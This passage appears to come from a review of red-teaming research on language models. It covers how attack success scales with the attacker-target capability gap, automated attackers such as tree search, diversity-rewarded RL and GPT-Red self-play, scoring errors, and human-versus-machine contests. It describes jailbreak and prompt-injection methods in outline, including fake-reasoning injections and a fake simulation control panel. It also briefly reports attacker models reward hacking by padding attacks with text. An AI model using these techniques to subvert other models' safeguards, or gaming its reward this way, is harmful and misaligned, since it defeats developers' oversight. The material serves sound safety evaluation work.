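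People who investigate real misuse also know what attackers try. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a September 2026 report with case studies of attempts to use Claude for malicious purposes over the previous eight months. Majumdar and colleagues note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, so a team that tests only clever new methods could overlook what criminals are doing. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* argues more broadly for outside testers, contrasting their curiosity with the defensive focus of in-house teams. However, HackerOne ran the demo with Anthropic and sells this kind of testing. Investigators can write down much of what they learn and give it to an automated attacker, so their knowledge is a better reason to have people choose what to test than to have them write every prompt.

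## How attack success changes with the gap between attacker and target

Human testers get better slowly, while the models they test improve every few months. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) studies how this affects red teaming by using language models in place of human testers. Because models vary in capability, the researchers could test attackers both weaker and stronger than their targets.

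The researchers tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with 29 targets in all. The attackers used four methods that imitate human red teamers. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts to get help with each of 50 harmful requests, and an attack on a request counted as successful if any attempt worked. The researchers measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

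More capable models were better attackers. For any given attacker, success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attack success also correlated with high scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, which might mean that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. But models tend to improve at most subjects at once, so this correlation is weak evidence about any one skill.

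Four of Meta's older Llama models, which had heavy safety training, were harder to break than their scores would suggest.

### The curve and its forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts attack success from the capability gap. They first convert each score to a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds: logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A score of 50% has a logit of 0, and the logit grows without limit as the score approaches 100%. The gap is then

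gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and the curve is a straight line in logits:

logit(attack success) = k × gap + b

The paper gives median values of k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With this slope, each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds of a successful attack by about 5.6.

To forecast human attack success, the researchers assume that a human red teamer would score 0.898. Against a target that scores 0.95, the gap in log-odds is 2.18 − 2.94, or about −0.77. Multiplying by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives log-odds of −2.12, which is a success rate of 11%.

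The value of b is doubtful, however. The paper's appendix lists a separate fit for each target, using the same equation, and 19 of the 23 targets that aren't outliers have a positive b. The median there is 1.23. The forecasts for people are very different with that value:

| Target's score | Gap | Human success if b = −0.79 | Human success if b = 1.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.44 | 49% | 88% |
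| 0.898 | 0 | 31% | 77% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% | 47% |
| 0.99 | −2.42 | under 1% | 5% |

One possible explanation is that −0.79 is the gap at which success reaches 50%, which would make b about 1.37, close to the appendix's median. A positive b also fits the finding that success drops sharply once the target is ahead. A curve of this shape is steepest at 50% success, which occurs when the target is somewhat stronger than the attacker if b is 1.23, but while the attacker is still ahead if b is −0.79.

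Both versions have the same slope, so the odds of success in each are about 66 times lower against a target that scores 0.99 than against one at the human level. But they differ in how soon human testers stop being useful. Against a target that scores 0.95, testers would succeed on about one request in nine in one version and nearly half in the other. The forecasts are least certain for the highest scores, because few models in the study scored near the top of the scale.

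### Why a falling success rate is ambiguous

Suppose a red team breaks one model on 49% of requests and its successor on 11%. The developer may have made the successor safer, or the successor may just be more capable. On the curve with b = −0.79, success falls by this much if the target's score rises from 0.85 to 0.95 while the testers stay the same. The success rates alone don't show which explanation is correct.

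The difference matters only when a claim covers attackers stronger than novices, and attackers can get stronger after release by switching to a better model. With the paper's stated values, an attacker who scores 0.70 would succeed on about 9% of requests against a target at 0.85. With a new assistant that scores 0.85, the same attacker would succeed on 31%.

The best recent evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injections. They consider these a fundamentally different problem from jailbreaks, so their experiment extends the earlier study more than it replicates it. They built 100 scenarios in which a model uses software tools for a user, and the attacker plants text in a tool's reply to make the model do something unrelated. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the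 attacker tries to get the model to record someone's vital signs in a health tracker. The researchers chose mostly harmless goals so that a model couldn't resist simply by recognising that an action was dangerous. A program checked whether the model had taken the exact action, which avoids much of the trouble with graders.

The attacker was 16 copies of one model, in eight teams of two. The copies shared notes and could see the best attempts so far. Each could test 20 attacks per scenario, for a total of 320. The table shows how often they succeeded within the first 150 attacks.

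| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

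An assessor who had only the three Flash models would have found no successful attacks on Gemini 4 Argon. Each model failed in all 100 scenarios, which by the rule of three suggests a true success rate below about 3%. That estimate is reasonable for those attackers, but Argon broke a copy of itself in 13% of scenarios, and in 34% when it used all 320 attempts.

Testers can try several attackers of increasing strength and see whether success rises. If it does, the weaker attackers were missing something. If it stays flat, all the attackers may still be too weak. Against Argon, the first three attackers had a success rate of zero, and the rate rose only with the fourth.

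More access can also reveal weaknesses. When Kurakin and colleagues let Gemini 3.8 Flash read Argon's reasoning, the attack success rate within 150 attempts rose from zero to 8%. Developers can usually give their own testers this access even if outside attackers will never have it.

A lower success rate also doesn't mean that each success does less harm, because an attacker who rarely breaks a strong model may get much better help when an attack does work. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured this effect for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology tests. The tax shrank as the models became more capable, and the strongest, Opus 4.6, lost very little under nearly all the attacks when it reasoned at full length.

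### How much depends on safety training

Attack success depends on more than the gap between attacker and target. The gap is zero when a model attacks a copy of itself, yet in the DeepMind experiment these attacks succeeded 83% of the time for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 18% for 3.7 Flash, 27% for 3.8 Flash and 13% for Argon. The open-weight models in the last three rows of the table also show that other factors matter, because they do well on standard capability tests but even the weakest attacker broke them more than 90% of the time.

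These differences are compatible with Panfilov and colleagues' method, which fits a separate curve to each target. Safety training can raise or lower a target's whole curve, as it seems to have done for the four Llama models. The median curve therefore predicts results poorly for a new model with unusual safety training. It's more useful for estimating how much better a stronger attacker might do against a target that testers have already attacked.

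Safety training can also change results much faster than capability does. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for attacks on models that use a web browser, which succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6. If the jailbreak curve applied here, explaining this drop by capability alone would require the model's MMLU-Pro score to have risen from, say, 85% to nearly 99%. That's far more than one generation is likely to gain, so most of the improvement probably came from better defences against that kind of attack. A stronger attacker might still get past them.

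Chance and scoring rules also affect measured success rates. *AMT-X* (2026), a study of attacks that unfold over several messages, repeated the same 42 attacks with the same script and got success rates from 66.7% to 78.6%. Its strict scoring rule, which required complete and usable detail, gave rates 19 to 33 percentage points lower than its lenient one. If two red teams use different rules, their results could therefore suggest a large change in safety when nothing has changed. A small drop in attack success between two models, each measured once, is weak evidence about the effect of the capability gap or about safety.

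### Whether a benchmark score measures attacking skill

The curve uses scores on a test of academic knowledge to measure attacking skill. This works fairly well across many language models, since a model that is better at one thing is usually better at others. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines about 40 tests into one scale, acknowledges that a single number oversimplifies a model's capabilities.

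Kurakin and colleagues compared attackers on a test closer to the task, ExploitBench, which measures how well models find and exploit software flaws. Argon scored 87.4% and was the best attacker. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, but each broke Argon in about 3% of scenarios. The researchers think skill at prompt injection correlates with other cybersecurity skills. The evidence for this is weak because there were only five attackers and one was far ahead of the rest.

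A single score is an even worse guide to people. The assumed human score of 0.898 matches a well-known estimate of how experts would do on MMLU, an older and easier test than MMLU-Pro. That estimate combines specialists in many subjects, and a single red teamer is unlikely to know all of them. A lower human score would make the forecast much more pessimistic. With b = −0.79, a person who scores 0.898 would succeed on 49% of requests against a target at 0.85, while a person who scores 0.80 would succeed on 20%. Against a target at 0.95, the person who scores 0.80 would succeed on 3%.

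On the other hand, people may be better attackers than their scores imply. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that models that outscore people on some academic tests can do worse than people on more realistic tasks. Getting a model to misbehave is more like a realistic task than an exam. A red teamer who knows no organic chemistry would lose marks on MMLU-Pro but could still find a new way to disguise a request.

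The scale also becomes unreliable near the top. Epoch AI explains that a test can't distinguish between models that are much too good for it, because they all score close to 100%. Using logits makes this problem worse. If a target's score rises from 85% to 86%, the curve predicts that the odds of a successful attack fall by about 13%. If it rises from 98% to 99%, they fall by about 70%. A few errors in the answer key could hide or create that one-point difference. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the broader objection that equal steps in log-odds needn't be equal steps in ability. Nobody knows whether going from 95% to 99% on a multiple-choice test makes a model as much harder to attack as the curve implies.

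Future studies could use harder tests, or measure attacking skill directly by trying every attacker on the same targets. A direct measure would avoid the problem with academic scores, but researchers would have to update it as the targets changed.

### Attackers who learn, use tools or train for the job

The human forecast also assumes that people's ability is fixed and that they stop after 25 attempts. Real red teams keep notes, share tricks and return to the same developer's models for months. The DeepMind experiment shows how much saved strategies can help even when the attacker's general ability doesn't change. Gemini 3.8 Flash broke its own copy in 9% of scenarios without stored strategies, and in 39% when it could save what had worked and use it in later scenarios. Argon's success rate against the same target rose from 65% to 95%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the weaker attacker, the curve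 would predict a similar gain if its test score rose from 85% to 94%.

OpenAI found that success rises with the number of times an attacker can query the target, and that attackers who can refine an attack use those queries more efficiently than those who simply try again. When copies of Argon attacked Argon, their success rate rose from 13% after 150 attempts to 34% after 320. It would have reached only about 26% if every attempt had the same independent chance of working, so the copies probably learned from earlier failures.

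It's hard to forecast a more persistent attacker's success from a result for 25 attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studied attacks that try many random variations of a prompt until one works. Earlier work had generally described the growth in success with a power law, which would let testers extrapolate from a short test to a long one, but the study found that no fixed power law fits. It covered only medium-sized open-weight models, but it's a reason to distrust simple extrapolation. Attackers with a forecast success rate of 11% for 25 attempts could succeed much more often over several weeks, as AISI's record of eventually finding universal jailbreaks suggests.

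Human testers can also have a strong model write and refine their attacks. Their ability to produce attacks is then limited less by their own test score than by the model's, though they may still be unable to judge the target's answers. The forecast is most relevant to people working without AI, and few professional red teams will continue to work that way.

Training an attacker for the task can further weaken the link between general ability and attack success. RL-Hammer, an attacking model trained through trial and error, succeeded against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which were among the strongest models at the time. Kurakin and colleagues cite it as an example of training a small model to attack a larger one, and it is a clear exception to the idea that the weaker side usually fails. The choice of target still mattered a great deal, as RL-Hammer's success rate was 98% against GPT-4o and 26%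 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

That kind of skill is hard to pass on in a written description. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* reports that handmade copies of several published attacks, including RL-Hammer's, failed in all 40 attempts on newer models. The newer models may have been much more robust, or the copies may have lost what made the trained attacks effective. The paper favours the first explanation because the models resisted even without protective instructions. That result rules out only the instructions as the cause, and doesn't show how well the original attacker would have done.

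Few outsiders can repeat the original attacks to settle such questions. Kurakin and colleagues found that most developers of adaptive attackers don't share their code or models, for fear of misuse. They could compare their method with only one public attacker, Prompt Siren. With an older Gemini model's external defences switched on, Prompt Siren broke the model in 2 of 80 scenarios, while their own method broke it in 6 with no more than 25 queries each.

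Results for human attacks on current models fit the direction of the forecast. Attacks that people wrote for Gray Swan's public arena now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But testers reused old attacks on these new models, so the people who wrote them had no chance to adapt. Someone who spent weeks studying Argon might do considerably better, but the published figures don't include a test of that.

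## Building an automated red team

Most automated red teams repeat the same four steps. An attacker proposes an attack, a program runs it against the target, a scorer grades the response, and the attacker uses the grade to choose its next proposal. The attacker is usually a language model without safety training, because a safety-trained model might refuse to help. The main designs differ in what they keep from one round to the next. A prompted attacker keeps only a record of its recent attempts, while reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) changes the attacker's weights. Some systems also store attacks, or written explanations of why attacks worked.

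### Attackers that revise their attempts

In the simplest design, testers give an existing model, the attacker, a harmful request and tell it to get the target model to comply. When the target refuses, the attacker reads the refusal and rewrites the prompt. This takes no training and no access to the target's weights, so outsiders can do it too. In a tree search, the attacker writes several versions of the prompt at each step, and a program drops the weak ones and builds on the rest.

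*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, June 2026) compared these methods with two cheaper ones on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. It covered 7,826 harmful intents, or harmful things someone might want a model's help with, in ten categories. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks, and a panel of three AI judges reviewed every apparent success. The table shows how often at least two judges confirmed a success.

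| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 11.51% | 6.10% |
| Rewriting one prompt after each refusal (only some subcategories tested) | 7.98% | 4.30% |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.67% | 0.54% |
| Fixed disguises such as ciphers and role play | 0.18% | 0.04% |

The rates aren't quite comparable, since a tree search attempt includes many prompts and a disguise attempt includes only one. But that can't explain the whole difference. Even if each of the 85 successful disguises against Opus 4.8 had worked for a different intent, they would have covered only 1.1% of the intents.

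Revision seems to work quickly or not at all. Of the 477 successful tree searches against Fable 5, 247 succeeded at the first step, and Franco concludes that further steps help an attacker little. That may be true only of this attacker, a fairly small model whose searches went at most three steps deep. In Google DeepMind's experiment with stronger attackers, success was still rising after 150 attempts.

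### Rewarding variety as well as success

Reinforcement learning takes more resources than prompting, but a trained attacker can apply its skill to new targets and goals. The main problem is repetition. For example, Perez and colleagues' attacker settled on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

Suppose an attacker has three tactics, which succeed 90%, 60% and 50% of the time. If each success earns one point, the first tactic averages 0.9 points per attempt, and using either of the others lowers that average. Training therefore pushes the attacker towards using the first tactic every time. The red team gets thousands of copies of one attack and learns almost nothing about the other two weaknesses.

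Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this at OpenAI by rewarding variety too. Their attacker makes a series of attempts at the same goal. From the second attempt on, the reward for an attack p_T is

R = S(p_T) × D(p_T) × L(p_T)

D(p_T) = 1 − max sim(p_t, p_T), taken over all earlier attempts t < T

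S is the scorer's grade for success, D measures variety, and L lowers the reward for long attacks. The function sim compares the style of two attacks and ignores their subject as far as possible. Training maximizes the attacker's expected reward across many goals. Because the terms are multiplied, an attack with a very low S or D earns almost nothing.

In the example, suppose that two attacks have a similarity of 0.95 if they use the same tactic and 0.2 if they use different ones. If we leave out L, a second attack with the best tactic now earns 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 points, while switching to the 60% tactic earns 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Over three attempts, repeating the best tactic earns 0.99 points in total, while using each tactic once earns 1.78.

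Against GPT-4 Turbo, an attacker rewarded only for success succeeded 96% of the time but scored 0.02 for diversity. An attacker trained with the full method succeeded 79% of the time and scored 0.14. An untrained attacker scored 0.24 but almost never succeeded.

The trained attackers also learned to earn rewards without doing the task, since they could make attacks look more varied by adding arbitrary text. This is why the formula penalises length. The 79% success rate is based on whether a general moderation filter flagged the reply. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether replies met the specific goals they had set, the success rate was only about 3%.

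### Keeping attacks, or reasons why they worked

According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), automated attackers at the time either repeated known strategies or found new ones that didn't work. Researchers have since tried several ways to make attacks both varied and successful.

An automated red team can store its attacks in an archive, usually a grid with a cell for each combination of features, such as a type of harm and a style of attack. The program picks attacks from the archive, alters or combines them, and tests the results. A new attack competes only with the one already in its cell, so a weak attack of a rare kind can survive even if a common kind works much better. Earlier archives stored only prompts, but *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) applies this approach to training attackers.

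Archives can also make findings easier to use. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each cell by strategy and encoding, so defenders can sort the attacks and decide what to fix first. However, someone has to choose the features that define the cells, and an archive can look full while missing a kind of attack that no cell covers. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids a fixed grid by grouping attacks whose wording is compatible, though these groups may be harder to interpret.

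A stored attack also doesn't show why it worked. If it fails against a new version of the target, the developer may have fixed the weakness, or the attack may not suit the new setting. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a team of AI agents that works more like a research group. Before each attack, one agent writes down why it expects the target to fail and what evidence would disprove that explanation. A second agent designs the attack, and a third compares the result with the explanation. The system keeps an explanation only after at least three tests confirm it. Every ten rounds, another agent reviews the work for gaps and successes that exploit the scorer.

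Mao and colleagues tested the method on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running three different models. They allowed one attempt at each new task, with no feedback. Attacks using the explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method. Removing the reviewing agent hardly changed success during the search (74.0% against 72.5%), but lowered success on new tasks by about 18 percentage points. So an attacker's success during a search is a poor guide to whether its findings will apply elsewhere.

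The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 while the rival methods used Qwen-3.7-Max to search for attacks. On one of the three benchmarks, that benchmark's published attacks did slightly better than the new method against both coding agents. The evidence that explanations help with repairs is more encouraging. When Mao and colleagues patched the conditions identified in the explanations, attack success on another benchmark fell by 41 percentage points.

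### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red combines revision with reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. OpenAI started with the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much compute as it had for reinforcement learning on recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI calls this the largest published training run of its kind for safety.

GPT-Red, the attacker, and the defending models train against each other through self-play. In each round, the system picks a task, a defending model and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking simulated private data. GPT-Red can try out attacks on the defender a limited number of times and usually sees how it responds. It then submits one final attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if that attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and also finishes the user's task. Without the requirement to finish the task, a defender could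 learn to resist attacks by refusing to do anything.

The training environment determines what GPT-Red may change. In a browsing task, for example, it might control one web page but not the search tool. Other environments let it control the body of an email, an advertisement on a page, or a few unimportant files. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and GPT-Red gets no reward for them. Without these limits, it could learn to succeed by changing things that a real attacker couldn't reach. OpenAI made most of the environments from tasks it already used to train its models' ordinary abilities, so the range of attacks can grow as the models take on more kinds of tasks.

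In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tactics. OpenAI then used many defenders with different strengths, which pushed GPT-Red to look for each one's weakness. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that an early version found against one didn't always work on the others. So OpenAI got varied attacks partly by choosing varied defenders, whereas the 2024 method had relied on a term in the reward.

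Training the defenders alongside the attacker also helped. An attacker trained against fixed defenders did well against them but worse against new ones. During self-play, the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker's success rate dipped until it found another. Later versions of the attacker were nearly always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender.

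Training made the biggest difference on hard tasks. OpenAI had GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 attack a coding agent in ten new scenarios, and both could apply lessons from one scenario to the next. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, so its results are mainly evidence about prompt injection.

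### What the 0.05% failure rate measures

OpenAI reports that after training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as a user and tries to override its instructions. The test environments were new to the model, so it hadn't simply memorised particular cases. But GPT-Red had finished training before it could learn from the new model's defences. During self-play, the attack success rate dipped whenever the defender had just learned to resist the attacker's latest strategy, and the 0.05% may reflect a similar dip. A harder test would let GPT-Red resume training against GPT-5.6 Sol, or use an attacker that OpenAI had developed separately.

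The figure is also an average over all attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts aren't independent, and some types of attack work much more often than others. In one type that GPT-Red discovered, the attacker imitates the target's own reasoning. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these attacks on OpenAI's benchmark, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1, but its 4.1% failure rate is still about 80 times the overall average.

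OpenAI made the test harder for indirect prompt injections, which arrive in material such as web pages. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded some datasets and all coding tasks for agents from this training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests, though errors in the test data may account for some of the failures. These results are still a better measure than the 0.05% figure of how well the training carries over to harder or less familiar attacks, although the attacks still came from GPT-Red.

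### How scoring errors change the result

All of these designs depend on a scorer, which can report a success that didn't happen or miss one that did. False reports are a particular problem when real successes are rare. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test that reported many jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Let π be the share of attempts that really succeed, η the chance that the scorer recognises a real success, and φ the chance that it flags a harmless reply. The share of reported successes that are real is then

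πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

According to the paper, simple scorers that look for telltale words catch about 90% of successful attempts but also count about 30% of failed attempts as successes. If 10% of attempts really succeed, only 25% of the reported successes are real. If 1% succeed, the share falls to about 3%.

A long search gives the scorer more chances to make such mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request and found that it benefited heavily from false reports of success. A scorer that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would report about ten successes in 10,000 attempts against a model that never failed. Training an attacker against the scorer can make the problem worse, because it rewards attacks the scorer wrongly counts as successes as much as real ones.

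The same study compared AI judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy was often close to chance. The judges would probably do better in ordinary use, because people labelled only replies that another AI judge had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that are easy to grade.

Franco's panel of three judges was meant to guard against false reports, but one judge confirmed 99–100% of the cases, so nearly every case needed only one more vote for a majority. In a revised version of the study, Franco used five newer judges and required four to agree. The success rate of tree search fell from 11.5% to 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and from 6.1% to 5.0% for Fable 5, with no change to the attacks or the models. The revision also added a newer model, Fable 5.1. The next table combines tree search and persuasion and shows how the results depend on how many judges must agree.

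| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 does best under every rule, but whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 does worst depends on the rule. Requiring all five votes gives Gemini 3.8 Flash a great deal of influence, because it confirmed only 20% of cases while the other judges confirmed 58% to 67%. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is also less certain because a newer model wrote the attacks against it.

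Part of Fable 5's lead comes from empty replies, which it returned to 44% of these attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a non-empty reply, tree search succeeded about equally often against both models (9.7% and 10.1%), although Fable 5 remained much more resistant to persuasion. The empty replies are a good result for a claim that users can't get harmful help, but less reassuring for one about how the model behaves once it answers.

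Scoring is easier when an attack has to cause a visible action. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), AI judges checked whether attacks on agents had produced a specified effect and agreed with human reviewers on 94% of cases in one sample and 98% in another. All the errors were false reports of success. This approach suits prompt injections, where the goal might be to delete a file, but it can't show whether an answer about chemistry would work.

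A successful attack that the judge misses is more serious for a clean result, and a panel that reviews only flagged replies can't catch it. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked 270 replies and found 26 harmful ones that the AI judge had passed, about 13% of the harmful replies in the sample. Franco found that about a fifth of confirmed jailbreaks opened with something like a refusal or a warning before giving the harmful content, so a judge that read only the opening would miss them.

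If a scorer misses a third of successful attacks, as FAR.AI's graders did in biology, a search that produces one success has a 33% chance of wrongly appearing clean. With three successes and independent errors, the chance falls to about 4%. But if the scorer can't recognise a certain kind of harm, it will miss every example, and a longer search won't help. People can look for such blind spots by reading a random sample of the replies the scorer marked as safe, provided they can recognise the harm themselves.

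## Whether automated search finds failures people had not thought of

An automated red team can produce thousands of successful attacks without turning up anything that a person would have missed. What it finds may be:

- more attacks of a kind that people already know
- attacks of a new kind that people understand once they see them
- failures that people can't understand even when they see them

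If automated search often finds new kinds of attack, testers' imaginations limit a red team much less than they used to, but that limit remains if search only finds more attacks of known kinds. The worst outcome would be failures that nobody can understand, because testers might see one and dismiss it as noise.

Telling new attacks from known ones requires a list of what people already know. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures an attack's novelty by its distance from the starting examples, from patterns in public benchmarks and from known families of attack. This makes novelty testable, but an old trick may score high if its wording is unusual, and a new idea may score low if its wording is familiar. The list also omits attacks that people have tried but not published.

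### Contests between people and machines

In October 2025, people still outperformed automated search in the main published comparison. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work and adapted them to it. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and 71% of the time against a filter called PIGuard, which did better than most.

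The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded. Both people and an automated search attempted 29 of the scenarios. The search, which was allowed up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 69% of them, and the best individual succeeded in 75%. Two other people attempted all 29, and both did worse than the search.

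Nine months later OpenAI reported the opposite result: GPT-Red scored 84% and people scored 13%. The test used scenarios from a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). OpenAI removed the human attacks and had its own models write new ones against GPT-5.1. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack without testing it did about as well as the people. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red, which had trained for this, did better still.

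Automated methods have also beaten a safeguard that people had fully broken only once in over 3,700 hours of attempts. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported a universal jailbreak of that safeguard, with about $330 in query costs after months of development.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

The two contests counted human success differently. Nasr and colleagues treated all the participants as a single attacker, so one success by anyone counted for everyone. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of succeeding in a scenario, their average success rate would be 1%, but the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be over 99%. The automated search was run only once on each scenario. Nasr and colleagues think several runs would have helped it a lot, because its results varied so much between runs.

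OpenAI's comparison uses an average, which puts the human participants at a disadvantage. Anyone could enter the contest, participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. GPT-5.1 was added partway through and received fewer attempts than any other model. Participants also had to hide their attacks so that the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of trouble. GPT-Red's task was easier unless its attacks had to meet the same requirement.

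GPT-Red could also get better feedback than the people did. The tool it uses to query a target can return the probabilities that the target assigned to each word, along with comments from AI judges. The people worked through a web page that showed them what the agent did. It's unclear how far the 13% reflects attacks aimed at GPT-5.1. OpenAI's paper describes the contest data as attacks written by people, and the contest covered 13 models. If OpenAI replayed those attacks on GPT-5.1, many of them were written to break other models.

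*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates have to estimate the same quantity, and the scoring has to measure that quantity accurately in each case. In one of its examples, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for GCG, the method that searches for nonsense strings. They gave the new method 392 tries at each request and GCG one. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

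To test how much repetition alone achieves, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, on a setting that made its replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best of which reached 88%, though with a different judge. A high success rate after many automated attempts may therefore include little beyond what repeating the original requests would have produced.

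Scoring errors can also create a difference where none exists. In another of the paper's examples, two models each fail on half of the attacks, and the judge scores 80% of each model's replies correctly. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. The same problem could affect comparisons between human and automated attacks, because automated attacks sometimes contain nonsense that makes the target ramble, and judges can misclassify the rambling as harmful help.

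The contests are decent evidence that automated attackers have improved a great deal, since GPT-Red's lead over ordinary GPT-5.5 doesn't depend on how anyone counted the people. They are poor evidence about novelty, because an attacker could win every scenario with familiar tricks, and one that almost always lost could still discover a new kind of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe some red teaming as an "existence proof", which needs only one good example and makes a rate irrelevant.

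### Who found the new attacks first

OpenAI's best candidate for a new kind of attack is one in which the attacker imitates the target's own reasoning. OpenAI calls it a "novel class" that an early version of GPT-Red found, and it worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. A footnote in the GPT-Red paper qualifies this claim, describing the attack as "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it and crediting *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) with discovering it at about the same time. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* also proposes an explanation for why the attack works, so people can understand it.

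People also used fake reasoning in the contest that OpenAI borrowed for its comparison. Dziemian and colleagues had AI models sort the contest's attacks into 27 strategies. Fake reasoning appeared in 13,878 submissions and had the highest success rate of any strategy, at 4.3%. The label is broad and may cover cruder attacks than GPT-Red's. Still, the contest took place in late 2025, so the general idea was probably in wide use before or around the time GPT-Red found it. GPT-Red seems to have added a much more effective version, although 4.3% is an average over many models and participants of every skill level.

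This result still favors automated search, because if GPT-Red arrived at the idea through trial and error, a red team without those 464 people could have found it the same way. But people had already thought of this failure. OpenAI also says its automated red teaming found a new class of prompt injection against Atlas, its web browser, and that this led to a security update, though "new" may again mean new to OpenAI.

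Other searches have mostly recombined known techniques. Nasr and colleagues' search tried encodings, several languages, fake system logs and other disguises, but the researchers noticed no strategy that was completely new to the literature or the internet. This was only an impression from looking through the attacks, but it is what one would expect from a language model trained on text describing known attacks.

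Individual people can still come up with attacks that work across many scenarios and models. In the most general attack in the contest, the attacker tells the model that it is inside a simulation and supplies a fake control panel. One participant submitted all 63 versions of this attack, which were nearly identical and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### Go programs and the HAWK signature scheme

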